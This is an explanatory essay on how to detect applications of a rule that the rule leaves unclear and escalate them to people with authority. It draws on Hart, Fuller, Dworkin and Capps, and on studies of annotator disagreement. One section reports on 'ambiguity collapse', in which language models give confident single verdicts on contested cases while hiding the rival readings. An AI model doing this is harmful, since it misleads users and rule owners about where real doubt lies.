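# Detecting Unclear Applications of a Rule and Escalating Them to Humans

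## What does it mean for a rule to leave a case unclear?

Organisations write rules in general words and must apply them to particular cases. If a social media company bans hate speech, somebody must decide whether a given post is hate speech, and if a shop takes back unworn goods, somebody must decide whether a given pair of shoes is unworn. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of this work. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) lists some of the uses. Platforms have LLMs label posts, a few judges have consulted them about the meaning of words in legal texts, and AI developers train models to check their own answers against a written set of principles, often called a constitution. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue, because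 reviewing each book by hand would have taken too long.

A rule clearly covers or clearly excludes many cases. The difficult cases are the ones where it does neither, because a system built to return a label will usually return one there too. Somebody has to notice that the application is unclear, and then either settle it or pass it to a person with authority to settle it, which is called escalation. Both steps depend on what "unclear" means. Legal philosophers have argued about that since the 1950s, largely through one small example.

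### The rule against vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. He was answering the American legal realists, who stressed how little legal rules constrain judges. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart thought many realists had focused on difficult appeal cases and so overestimated how often the law is uncertain.

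A family car is clearly a vehicle. Hart argued that general words would be useless for communication without standard instances like this one, which nobody doubts. He called these the core. A bicycle is harder to classify because it has wheels and carries a person, as a car does, but has no engine and makes little noise. Hart put it, along with roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes, in the penumbra, which contains the debatable cases where the word neither obviously applies nor obviously fails to apply. Actual usage supports him on the bicycle, at least. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reports that in large collections of English text, writers do call a bicycle a vehicle, though rarely.

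Logic cannot settle whether a rule covers a case in the penumbra. "No vehicles may enter; this is a vehicle; so it may not enter" is a valid argument, but the dispute is about whether this is a vehicle, and the rule does not specify that. Hart concluded that someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word covers the case, with all the practical consequences of that decision.

The war memorial example comes from Hart's critic Lon Fuller. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked whether the rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. Some later versions use a tank instead. Fuller was challenging Hart's idea of a core of easy cases, arguing that the word alone never settles even those. He argued that we know a car must stay out only because we can see roughly what the rule is for. A noisy car would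 defeat the rule's purpose whether that purpose is quiet or the safety of people out walking.

Schauer replies that the example has force only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies as their memorial, nobody would have thought the rule raised a question. That seems right, but the memorial can raise two separate doubts. One is whether the object is still a vehicle, as with a tank whose moving parts have been welded in place. The other is whether a rule against vehicles should keep out a vehicle that will never disturb or injure anyone. This second doubt depends on how far the people who apply a rule may depart from its wording to serve its purpose, and legal systems differ on that. For a language model, the answer has to come from its instructions. A working truck on a pedestal may be a plain violation if the model is told to follow the wording,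 and plainly acceptable if it is told to follow the purpose. The case is unclear if the model has no instruction about which to follow.

Hart returned to the park in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), to explain why better drafting does not get rid of the penumbra. People who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. A council that bans vehicles has chosen peace in the park over the convenience of motorists. If a child then arrives in an electric toy car, the council's aim is unsettled until somebody makes a fresh choice, because it has never weighed peace against that child's pleasure. Hart used the term "open texture" to mean that a rule's application will be in question at some point, however smoothly the rule works in ordinary cases. Rules of interpretation reduce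 the uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting.

The term "open texture" goes back to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who meant that a word could turn out to be vague in extreme, hypothetical circumstances. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that Hart used the term quite differently, mainly to argue that, as a matter of policy, rules work better when their users keep some discretion. Hart's chapter supports this reading at least in part, since he wrote there that one could freeze a definition in advance, but only by settling "in the dark" questions that are better settled when they arise.

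The width of the penumbra depends on the rule. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) applies Hart's account to the principles that developers give to AI systems, and points out that the problem is much worse for rules about abstractions such as helpfulness or fairness than for rules about vehicles. Even abstractions have a core of clear cases, though. Hart's example was a law that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate". Anyone would call a price unfair if it held the public to ransom for a vital service, but most real prices will be harder to judge.

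### Five reasons for doubt

"Unclear" covers several different troubles, and they call for different remedies.

A wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss *Snell*, an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". The word can mean making land look attractive, looking after its natural features, or altering an outdoor space more generally. Whether the installation counts depends on which meaning the policy uses, so learning more about the trampoline won't help.

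Vagueness occurs when a single meaning has no sharp boundary. Schauer describes a continuum of memorials from a bronzed and welded tank to a fully working truck with its keys removed. Everyone may agree that a vehicle is something that can carry people or goods, yet not know where on that continuum a disabled one stops counting as a vehicle. An ambiguous term can also be vague. Even after the insurer and the customer settle on a sense of "landscaping", some jobs will be borderline within that sense.

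Some cases are unclear because whoever made the rule never considered the question they raise. In a survey of how courts read statutes, the Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises the US Congress, includes drones among the puzzles for the rule against vehicles in the park. A drone carries nobody and need not touch the ground. A council that was thinking of traffic on the paths made no decision about drones, and adjusting the meaning of "vehicle" to include or exclude them would hide the fact that someone is making a new choice.

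Rules can also conflict. A federal statute made it an offence to wilfully obstruct the mail or its carrier, and in *United States v. Kirby* (1868) an officer had arrested a mail carrier. Read literally, the statute made this ordinary act of law enforcement a crime, but the Supreme Court held that it did not cover the arrest. The statute and the law authorising arrests are each clear enough alone, and the doubt arises because both apply. Fuller's memorial, on its purposive reading, is a similar case, but there the conflict is between a single rule's wording and its aim.

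Finally, facts may be missing. A keeper reports "a scooter on the east path" without saying whether it had an engine. A scooter with a petrol engine would be close to the core of the rule, but a child's push-scooter would belong with the roller skates.

Missing facts are a problem with the file, while the other four sources of doubt are problems with the rule. The test is whether the doubt would remain if the file were complete. If it would not, the remedy is to find out more. If a reader who knew everything about the trampoline or the drone would still hesitate, more investigation won't help, and the case needs someone who can say what the rule means or change it (its rule owner). A problem with the rule does not imply bad drafting, given Hart's argument that even careful drafters cannot avoid open texture and should not try to do so regardless of the consequences.

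In practice, missing facts and doubts about the rule often occur together. In the push-scooter case, finding the missing fact may reveal a doubt about the rule.

### Contested cases and indeterminate cases

A case is contested when competent, informed readers disagree about how the rule applies to it, which a survey can in principle establish. A case is indeterminate when the rule, together with every accepted means of interpreting it, does not give a single right answer. Philosophers dispute whether any case is indeterminate.

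David Turner built an online game that asks players which of a series of things violate Hart's rule, and Luu analysed the responses in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*. The 36,902 players gave 9,432 different sets of answers. The most common set came from 11.7% of players. The next two, from 8.5% and 6.5%, differed from each other only on whether a broken-down wartime tank in a memorial breaks the rule. Many players still found the game easy. The top comment on Hacker News, where most players came from, called every answer crystal clear. Another commenter, Michael Chermside, replied that a rule is clear only if different people give the same answers, however certain each of them feels.

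These figures measure agreement on a whole list, which falls quickly as the list grows. If nine in ten people gave the majority answer to each of twenty questions, and dissent on each question was independent of dissent on the others, only about 12% would give the majority answer to all twenty (0.9 to the twentieth power). So 11.7% is compatible with broad agreement on most individual items. The split over the tank is better evidence of a contested case, because two large groups disagreed about it but agreed on everything else. It still falls a little short of the definition, because nobody checked that the players were competent and informed.

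Readers may disagree about a case that the rule settles because some of them overlooked an instruction or a precedent. They may also agree about a case that the rule leaves open, out of habit or a shared assumption. A system that measures disagreement therefore detects contested cases at best, and it takes a separate argument to show that the rule has no answer.

### Four things a system can do

A person with a clear rule can apply it. If the rule is unclear, he must either choose "at his peril" or seek further guidance from an authority, as Hart put it in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. A software system has two more options, and the four differ in who has the case afterwards.

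Suppose that a model answers enquiries for the park. If it decides, it tells the visitor whether the bicycle may come in, and the matter ends there unless the visitor objects. If it asks, it puts a question to the visitor whose answer would settle or change how the rule applies, such as whether a scooter has an engine, and it still decides the case itself once the visitor replies. If it abstains, it gives no verdict and passes the case to nobody else, so the visitor must look for help elsewhere or take a chance. If it escalates, it passes the case to a human with authority to decide it, perhaps the head keeper or the council.

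A model withholds its own verdict whether it abstains or escalates, so people easily confuse the two. But escalating also gives the case to someone else, which makes a big difference to the visitor at the gate, whose case might otherwise be left with no one.

Whom the model should ask depends on why the case is unclear. A visitor to the park can supply a missing fact, but has no authority to say whether the council meant to ban drones, and may well have an interest in one answer. That question has to go to the council or to someone acting for it. Sometimes, though, the person using the model also owns the standard. When a manager asks a model to pick the most "qualified" applicant, the model can ask the manager what "qualified" should mean. Escalating a case also doesn't always bring it to the rule's owner. A head keeper may have authority to let in one drone this afternoon but not to decide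 how the park will treat drones from now on.

It is still legitimate to decide a doubtful case. Somebody has to decide it eventually, and if the stakes are low, a sensible guess that the visitor can challenge may serve everyone better than waiting a week for the council.

### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that a model will decide an unclear case without showing that there was anything to decide. They call this ambiguity collapse. It occurs when a model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and produces a single resolution, bypassing the ways people ordinarily argue over meaning and justify it. They use "ambiguity" to include vagueness. In the Iowa library example, the Bible is their borderline case because it certainly contains passages that allude to sex acts. A "yes" or "no" from the model classifies the book as if the case were clear and leaves out the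 reasons for the opposite answer.

People and institutions also settle on a single reading of an unclear rule all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that LLMs differ because they do this cheaply and at enormous scale, in confident prose that users tend to take as final. They add that an LLM's reading lacks the identifiable author and route of appeal that a court ruling has.

They sort the resulting risks into three levels. At the level of process, people lose the occasion to deliberate and the skills that come with practice, and the power to decide what terms mean moves from publicly accountable bodies to the companies that build and deploy models. At the level of output, the answer misleads the user, who does not see the rival readings, takes the model's value judgement for a neutral finding, or never learns that the case fitted none of the available labels (a gap, in the terms used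 above). At the level of the ecosystem, effects build up over many decisions. One reading can become the default when other people reuse a model's labels as ground truth, and a deliberately vague phrase can stop holding a coalition together once a model has fixed its meaning.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* is a conceptual work that illustrates harms without measuring how often they occur. It cites several empirical studies to support the claim that students who lean on LLMs reason less well. Its support for the claim that whole societies will lose their tolerance for ambiguity is popular commentary and an analogy with drivers who rely on satellite navigation.

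Gur-Arieh and colleagues also limit the charge considerably by conceding that models must often select one interpretation to be useful, and that collapse is a concern only where it leads to one of the harms they list. For example, a park assistant would not be useful if it answered every question about bicycles with a survey of Hart and Fuller. Choosing a single reading is therefore not a fault in itself, and the stakes and the chance of correction matter as much as the doubt.

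The definition also applies only where a term "genuinely" admits more than one legitimate reading, which is hard to establish from the outside. "Not allowed" is the right answer for the family car, but the same answer for the memorial tank may be a collapse, and a critic can't distinguish the two cases from the output alone. To call the answer about the tank a collapse, the critic needs independent grounds for thinking that the rule leaves that case open, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues expressly set aside the dispute among legal philosophers over when, if ever, legal meaning is fully determinate.

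## Are there cases that a rule really does not decide?

Judges disagree about this, as philosophers do. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether courts should defer to a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The majority held that every statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find for themselves. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress's instructions sometimes don't settle the question, and that choosing a reading is then closer to making policy than to interpreting law.

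### Discretion and purpose

Kagan's position is close to Hart's. Hart held that judges have discretion in the penumbra, where they must choose an answer because the rule does not supply one. He wrote in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that, outside the extreme cases, nobody could treat what makes a rate "fair" as having "one uniquely correct answer to be found". Whoever sets the rate has to strike a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. Courts do something similar when they make a vague standard more definite or resolve a doubt about a statute.

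Hart thought that judges have to choose at the edges of a rule but can be plainly wrong about its core, and he rejected the view that the law is whatever judges say it is. He compared a legal system to an ordinary game, in which the scorer's ruling is final but can still be wrong because there is a scoring rule that the players can apply too. In a game of "scorer's discretion", by contrast, the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so no ruling can be mistaken.

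Fuller disagreed with Hart about where doubt arises. He thought that a rule's purpose can create doubt about a case the words seem to cover, and can also decide a case they seem to leave out. Besides the war memorial, he imagined a rule that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger whose train is late, sitting upright and snoring at three in the morning. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the officer reaches him before he falls asleep. Only the first man was asleep, yet most people would think the rule was meant for the second.

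Hart later accepted part of this, agreeing in the introduction to his collected essays (1983) that an obvious or agreed purpose can settle a case that the ordinary meaning of the words leaves open. But purposes can leave cases open too. If the railway wanted both to keep benches free and to keep out people with nowhere to live, the two aims conflict over a ticketed passenger who lies across three seats. Fuller's examples show that the words alone do not mark out the doubtful cases, but not that purpose resolves all of them.

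### Dworkin's right answers

Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have discretion of the kind Hart described. He distinguished two senses of the word. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol needs judgement, because it may be hard to tell who they are, while a sergeant ordered to take any five men is free to choose. Dworkin called the second kind "strong" discretion and argued that judges do not have it, even when no rule settles the case.

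Dworkin's reason was that the law contains principles as well as rules. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had murdered his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. Read literally, the New York statute on wills let him inherit. The court refused, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that such a principle binds judges as law, although they must weigh it against other principles and cannot apply it in the all-or-nothing way they apply a rule.

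"Hard Cases" (1975) describes how a judge could find the answer. Dworkin imagined a chess tournament whose referee must declare the game forfeit if one player "unreasonably" annoys the other. A grandmaster keeps smiling at his opponent to unnerve him. The referee has to ask what sort of game chess is, and whether a contest of intellect leaves room for psychological intimidation, because studying the word "unreasonably" cannot settle the matter. On Dworkin's account, a judge does the same for a whole legal system. Hercules, his imaginary judge of superhuman ability, would work out the set of principles that best justifies the existing statutes and precedents, and then decide what those principles require. Dworkin held that the parties already have a right to that decision before anyone announces it.

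Dworkin discussed vagueness in a 1978 essay, later republished as "Is There Really No Right Answer in Hard Cases?". Suppose a statute makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, and two people sign a contract on a Sunday. Dworkin argued that even if it is unclear whether the contract is sacrilegious, there can be a right answer about whether it is valid, because the law also needs a principle for handling vague words. Judges might, for instance, read the statute as invalidating only clearly sacrilegious contracts. Dworkin accepted that the arguments on each side could be exactly equal, but he expected such ties to be very rare in a developed legal system.

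One objection is that two judges with Hercules's abilities but different moral views could reach opposite results. Dworkin answered that a claim can be true even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. That answer is consistent, but his conclusion then depends on moral questions having right answers of their own, and a reader who doubts that they do has little reason to accept the conclusion. Shiner argues that Hart is partly to blame for the dispute because the language and images he used for judicial rule-making opened the way to Dworkin's critique.

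### Does vagueness leave gaps in the law?

A narrower argument for indeterminacy is based on vague words. A new tyre is not bald, and removing one molecule of rubber from a tyre that is not bald does not make it bald. Applying this reasoning repeatedly seems to show that no tyre is ever bald, so nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tyres. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. The conclusion is absurd, but it is hard to say which molecule makes the difference.

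In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argued that vagueness makes the law indeterminate, because in some borderline cases there is no single right answer to how the law applies to the facts. Vague laws are an important part of every legal system, so on his view every legal system has such cases.

Endicott recognised that his argument fails if vague words have hidden boundaries. Epistemicists, notably the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold that they do. On their theory, one particular molecule separates the bald tyres from the rest. The boundary depends on how all speakers of a language use the word and are disposed to use it, and small changes in use would move it. Nobody can follow those facts closely enough to know where the boundary lies, so a borderline case has a right answer that nobody can know.

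Most people find it hard to believe that a word like "yellow" has a sharp boundary. The best argument that it does is that the alternatives need sharp boundaries too. *Does the Law Ever Run Out?* (Capps, 2025) points out that a theory with a middle zone between "yellow" and "not yellow" replaces one sharp boundary with two, one at each end of the zone. Adding more zones to blur those boundaries creates more boundaries.

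Endicott and Capps agree that if epistemicism is true, and vague words have exact but unknowable boundaries, then vague wording never leaves the law without an answer. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues that this does not follow. A theory of vagueness is about what words mean, but a legal system still needs its own rules about what judges may do with them. Even if "vehicle" has an exact boundary, the legal system could let a judge decide either way whether a skateboard is a vehicle, and let that decision fix the law afterwards.

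The reverse is also possible. Silk describes a legal system in which vague words have no exact boundary in ordinary use, but judges must assume that the legislature used one particular standard and may not appeal to their own moral views. These judges would have no strong discretion, even though epistemicism would be false.

Silk applies the same reasoning to an argument by the philosopher Scott Soames. Soames asks whether a ban on vehicles in the park covers skateboards. A judge should presumably allow them if the council passed the ban to reduce pollution, but not if it wanted to reduce crowding. Soames thinks an epistemicist cannot justify the difference, because on that theory the word "vehicle" either already covers skateboards or does not. Silk replies that people's reasons for using a word may help fix its boundary. Evidence about the council's aim would then be evidence about what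 "vehicle" meant in its rule.

Silk presents these models as possibilities and does not claim that any actual legal system works like either of them. They are enough to show that vagueness does not by itself imply indeterminacy. Whether a borderline case has a legal answer depends on what the legal system requires judges to do when it is unclear whether a word applies.

### Capps on the sources of indeterminacy

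Capps, a law professor at Arizona State University, defends what he calls formalism, the view that in all or nearly all American cases the law leads a competent judge to one outcome. His view does not cover the choice of remedy and, unlike Dworkin's, does not require moral principles to be part of the law everywhere. He calls his conclusion tentative, but he claims more firmly that the scholars who dismiss formalism have not worked through the philosophy it depends on.

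Capps's positive argument begins with judges who were disciplined for deciding cases by tossing a coin. He asks what they did wrong if the law really did not decide those cases. Someone might answer that the law forbids arbitrary decisions. Capps replies that if the considerations on each side were truly balanced, every decision would be arbitrary, so no judge could obey the ban.

The punishments have a simpler explanation than that reply gives. The law can require a judge to weigh the arguments and give reasons without settling which result the reasons must support. A judge who tosses a coin fails this duty, even though two judges who meet it can reach opposite results. The punishments are therefore weak evidence that every case has an answer.

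Most of the article goes through the supposed sources of indeterminacy one at a time:

- **Permissive rules.** A rule may provide that a court "may" correct an error without requiring it to. Capps argues that officials have a legal duty to use such freedom for the common good, so the judge is still not free to do as she likes.
- **Balancing tests.** Courts weigh burdens on voters against the state's reasons for imposing them. Polling hours of 6:00 to 6:01 a.m. would clearly fail and hours of 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. would clearly pass. Capps thinks the balance tips somewhere in between, though nobody can name the minute.
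- **Silence.** If a statute penalises contractors who "blik" and never defines the word, Congress has made no law on the point, and a court should ignore the provision.
- **Contradictions.** Rules of priority remove most of them. A constitution overrides a statute, for example, and a later federal statute overrides an earlier one.

He answers the remaining sources, vagueness and ambiguity, at greater length, and both answers have weaknesses.

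To illustrate vagueness, Capps imagines an ordinance against yellow houses. Bob builds twenty-one houses in shades from clear yellow to clear orange, and the government sues him over all of them. Capps's first answer is that the burden of persuasion decides the borderline houses. The party asking the court to act must show that it is entitled to win. On one theory of vagueness, the statement "this house is yellow" is neither true nor false of a borderline house, so the government has not shown that it is true and Bob wins. On a rival theory, the statement is both true and false, and the government wins because it is true. Capps argues that the burden also covers doubts about where the borderline cases begin.

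This settles the lawsuit without settling what the rule covers. Suppose Bob goes to court first and asks for a declaration that a borderline shade is lawful. By Capps's default rule, the burden is now on Bob. On the first theory he loses, for the same reason the government lost before, even though the house and the ordinance are the same and only the person asking has changed. A court can use a burden of persuasion to decide a case when it cannot show that a word applies, but not to interpret the word. A park keeper who has no such procedural rule would get no help from this.

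Silk's objection applies to Capps's second answer, epistemicism, which works only if the law follows the exact boundary of the word. Capps assumes something close to this, since he takes a law's content to match what the lawmaker communicated unless another legal rule changes it.

If epistemicism is true, it is also hard to see how anyone could establish that a judge's guesses in the middle of the range are better than chance. Capps needs them to be better, because he accepts that the law does not guide a judge who can only guess at random. He compares judges to a cook who cuts two tablespoons of butter by eye. But a measuring spoon would show how far out the cook was, while under epistemicism no instrument could ever show a judge where yellow ends.

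Ambiguity in a statute seems to leave some cases undecided because a legislature has hundreds of members and no single mind. When a person says something ambiguous, what she meant decides between the readings, but Congress as a body may have intended only to pass the text. Capps replies that this argument would make even easy cases undecided. A federal statute makes it a crime to flog, beat or wound "any of the crew" of a vessel, and its grammar allows the reading that one must not flog the vessel, yet nobody has trouble choosing between the readings. He concludes that courts read a statute as if one imaginary person had written it, and ask what the evidence suggests that person meant. On this view, ambiguity leaves a case undecided only when the evidence is perfectly balanced.

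The flogging statute shows that some ambiguities have a right resolution, which Hart would not have denied. Cases are harder when the evidence supports both readings and competent readers weigh it differently. Capps needs there to be a correct way to weigh it, and imagining an author does not provide one. He notes that the fiction may differ between countries, since some legal systems may assume a reasonable legislature and others may not. A different imaginary author could have meant something different by the same words. Two factions may also vote for an ambiguous phrase because each reads it differently, in which case imagining a single author is a poor guide to what happened.

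### How many cases are hard?

People who believe that law is sometimes indeterminate disagree about how often. In the 1970s and 1980s, the critical legal studies movement argued that law was indeterminate nearly everywhere, often by pointing to conflicts between the values behind it. Ken Kress, in "Legal Indeterminacy" (1989), objected that values can conflict while people are making a law without conflicting in the law itself. He and Lawrence Solum, who wrote on the subject in 1987, both concluded that indeterminacy is real but moderate. Solum also distinguished cases in which the law permits any result from those in which it permits only two or three. Most hard cases are probably of the second kind. For example, a judge may be free to admit or exclude the skateboard, but not to fine its owner a million dollars.

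Judges tend to report that only a small minority of their cases are hard. Economic models of litigation suggest the opposite, because parties who can predict how a case will end have good reason to settle it. Joshua Fischman showed in "How Many Cases Are Easy?" (2021) that dissent rates cannot resolve this disagreement, because they do not reveal the share of easy cases in appeal courts.

The same dissent rate can result from very different shares of hard cases. Suppose that three-judge panels never split on easy cases and split on 9% of all their cases. If each judge is equally likely to vote either way in a hard case, panels will split in 75% of hard cases, so 12% of all cases are hard. If the judges share a background and each has a 90% chance of favouring the same side, panels will split in only 27% of hard cases, so a third of all cases are hard. The dissent rate would be even less informative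 if some judges kept quiet to avoid writing a dissent.

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) instead measured how well the court record predicts how a case will end. Their data came from 12 American states and included both state and federal courts. It covered 102,721 civil cases, the earliest from 1996 and the latest from 2022, with 835,190 filings and orders. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases and won 22%, and the parties settled the other 34%. The researchers trained a statistical model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. At each filing, the model forecast the outcome using only what was on the record by then, including how the most similar earlier cases had ended.

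The model predicted the outcome correctly for 61% of the test documents. Always guessing settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been correct for 45%. When the model gave a probability above 90% to a win for the plaintiff, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 95% for a loss. But it made such confident forecasts of a win or a loss for only about one document in twenty. Tort cases, such as personal injury claims, were the easiest to predict, and business, intellectual property and property disputes were the hardest.

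More information helped mainly where the outcome was already fairly clear. Lera and colleagues compared the full model with a simpler one given only basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of party. Among the most predictable documents, the two models' predictions rarely differed, and when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. Among the least predictable, the predictions differed on 45% of documents, and the full model had no advantage. The researchers also found that forecasts did not become more certain as the record grew, after adjusting for the length of the case.

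One would expect this if the law left the hardest cases open, but also if those cases depended on private evidence or a witness's performance at trial. The researchers say they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data. They suggest reading the share of near-certain cases as a lower bound on the share that are legally easy, but even that is doubtful, because a predictable case may not be legally easy. A company that sues an unrepresented customer for a debt may be almost sure to win, however doubtful its legal claim, because the customer will never reply and so nobody will test the claim.

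The sample also includes only disputes that somebody thought worth filing, and most applications of a rule never lead to a filing. The driver who turns back at the park gate, for example, appears in no court record. So none of these figures gives the share of hard cases among all the cases to which a rule applies.

### What disagreement means on each view

All of these views allow for contested cases. Capps accepts that two intelligent judges can disagree in good faith, and often do on appeal. The views differ over whether one of the judges must be mistaken. Dworkin would say that one must be, except in a rare tie. Capps would also say that one must be, and he thinks burdens of persuasion would settle even the ties. For Hart and Endicott, both judges may have understood the rule perfectly, because the rule does not determine an answer in that case. Epistemicists must say that one judge is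 wrong about the word, but if Silk is right, the law may still permit both decisions.

Silk observes that a decision in a borderline case can look arbitrary to the public whether the law had no answer or had one that nobody could know. Either way, judges need guidance on how to proceed and which reasons they may give.

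## Can human disagreement show which cases are contested?

Anyone who builds a detector for unclear cases has to test it on cases already labelled clear or unclear. No authoritative list of such cases exists, because philosophers and judges disagree about whether rules ever leave a case undecided. A practical substitute is to ask several people to apply the rule to each case and record how much they disagree.

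Most builders of datasets for language systems have instead used majority voting. They ask several annotators (people paid to label examples) about each item and keep the most common answer. A post that all five annotators call hate speech then gets the same label as a post that only three of them call hate speech. A "soft label" keeps the proportion instead, which would be 100% for the first post and 60% for the second. Researchers call this disagreement between annotators human label variation. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) write in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that AI researchers have known for over twenty years that a single correct interpretation is only a convenient idealisation.

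A soft label also gives a simple score for how contested a case is. If a share *p* of annotators say yes, the score is the variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. Someone still has to choose the score above which a case counts as contested.

### Disagreement that persists

Careless annotators would also produce a spread of answers. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested whether disagreement is only this kind of noise. It used natural language inference, in which people judge whether one sentence is true given another. This task resembles applying a rule because it often depends on whether a word covers what somebody has described. For example, one item depended on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

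Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. If a pair had one true answer, careless ratings would scatter around a single point, but if readers were split between two answers, the ratings would form two clusters. For each pair, the researchers fitted both patterns to some of the ratings and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had a single cluster, but in 20% a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. The held-back ratings tended to fall into the same clusters, which would not happen if the second cluster came from random mistakes.

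Giving raters more context did not reduce their disagreement. In a further experiment, raters saw two words, two sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences, and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer passages are more tiring to read, which might explain some of the increase, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the result exploratory. But a fuller description can give readers more to disagree about. Raters mostly agreed about whether "boating" implied "picnicking" when they saw only the two words, but they disagreed more when they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal.

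These raters had only brief instructions because the researchers wanted natural judgements. A detailed moderation policy might settle some of the raters' disagreements, so the 20% figure is not an estimate of how often people disagree under a written rule.

### Why people disagree

A stable split can have causes other than an unclear rule. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 510 inference items, 450 of which had 100 judgements each. They sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, in three groups:

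- **Uncertain meaning.** A speaker says that a stadium isn't large enough and that about forty thousand people squeezed in. Annotators disagreed about whether it follows that the stadium "doesn't hold many people", because "many" is vague.
- **Gaps in the guidelines.** One statement is true after a product's release but may be false before it, and the instructions don't tell annotators which time to assume.
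- **Annotators' habits.** People often accept a sentence that adds a small detail to the original, although strictly the detail does not follow.

By the researchers' counts, gaps in the guidelines contributed to about 22% of the first 389 items they categorised. A rule owner could resolve many of these by amending the instructions, but that would do little about careless reading.

Jiang and de Marneffe also found items that allowed several readings but produced little disagreement. For instance, given a sentence about technological advances in general, 82 of 100 annotators inferred that advances in electronics come in waves. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that a text has only one reasonable reading.

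The same 60/40 vote can also arise because every annotator is unsure, or because 60% are certain of one answer and 40% of the other. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) distinguish these cases by asking for a range instead of a single answer. An annotator rating how toxic a comment is marks the lowest and highest ratings that seem acceptable. A wide range indicates doubt, which Chen and Zhang call "ambiguity" (a different sense from the one used above). Narrow ranges in different places indicate disagreement. Chen and Zhang score disagreement by comparing the actual overlap between ranges with the overlap expected from randomly placed ranges of the same width, because wide ranges overlap more by chance.

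When individual annotators are unsure, the organisers give them more context, such as the comment a post replied to. When annotators disagree with each other, a small group discusses the case and writes a new guideline. Chen and Zhang tried this on 50 word pairs, which annotators rated for similarity, and 50 online comments, which they rated for toxicity. For the 10% of items with the most individual doubt, context reduced that doubt by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. For the 10% with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments.

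A tenth of 50 is only five items. Extreme scores also tend to move towards the average when measured again, but that would have happened with any remedy, and the researchers found a significant fall only with the matching one. As a side effect, the new guidelines made raters less certain about the most disputed word pairs, perhaps by giving them more to consider. When Chen and Zhang simulated giving each remedy only to the items that most needed it, average doubt and disagreement across the whole set both fell, but neither fall was statistically significant.

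Discussion is expensive. Participants earned $20 for an hour covering ten discussions, while annotators earned 30 to 50 cents per item. A platform's rule owner would also have to approve any new guideline, such as the one that treats statements about policies, rather than people, as not toxic.

### How many annotators are enough?

Few projects can afford 50 or 100 judgements per case, and with three or five, chance strongly affects whether annotators agree. Suppose competent readers are evenly split over a post. Three annotators chosen at random will all say yes 12.5% of the time (0.5³) and all say no equally often, so they will be unanimous 25% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of readers would say yes, *n* independent annotators are unanimous with probability *pⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The table gives this probability for three kinds of case.

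| Division among all readers | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 10 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25% | 6.25% | 0.2% |
| 80/20 | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 95/5 | 86% | 77% | 60% |

Three annotators will miss more than half of the cases on which a fifth of readers dissent, because all three will agree. They will also raise false alarms by splitting on 14% of clear cases if each annotator has a 5% chance of a careless slip.

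Imagine 1,000 posts, of which 900 are clear in this way and 100 divide readers 80/20. If three annotators label each post, they will disagree on about 128 clear posts and 48 contested ones, so flagging every disagreement produces a set that is nearly three-quarters clear posts. If five annotators label each post and only posts with at least two dissenters are flagged, the set will contain about 20 clear posts and 26 contested ones. Most flagged posts are then contested, but this method misses about 74 of the 100 contested posts and needs 5,000 judgements instead of 3,000.

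Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, required two dissenters when they selected strongly disputed items for a test. This is a reasonable way to get a small, reliable set of contested cases, but a poor way to estimate how many exist.

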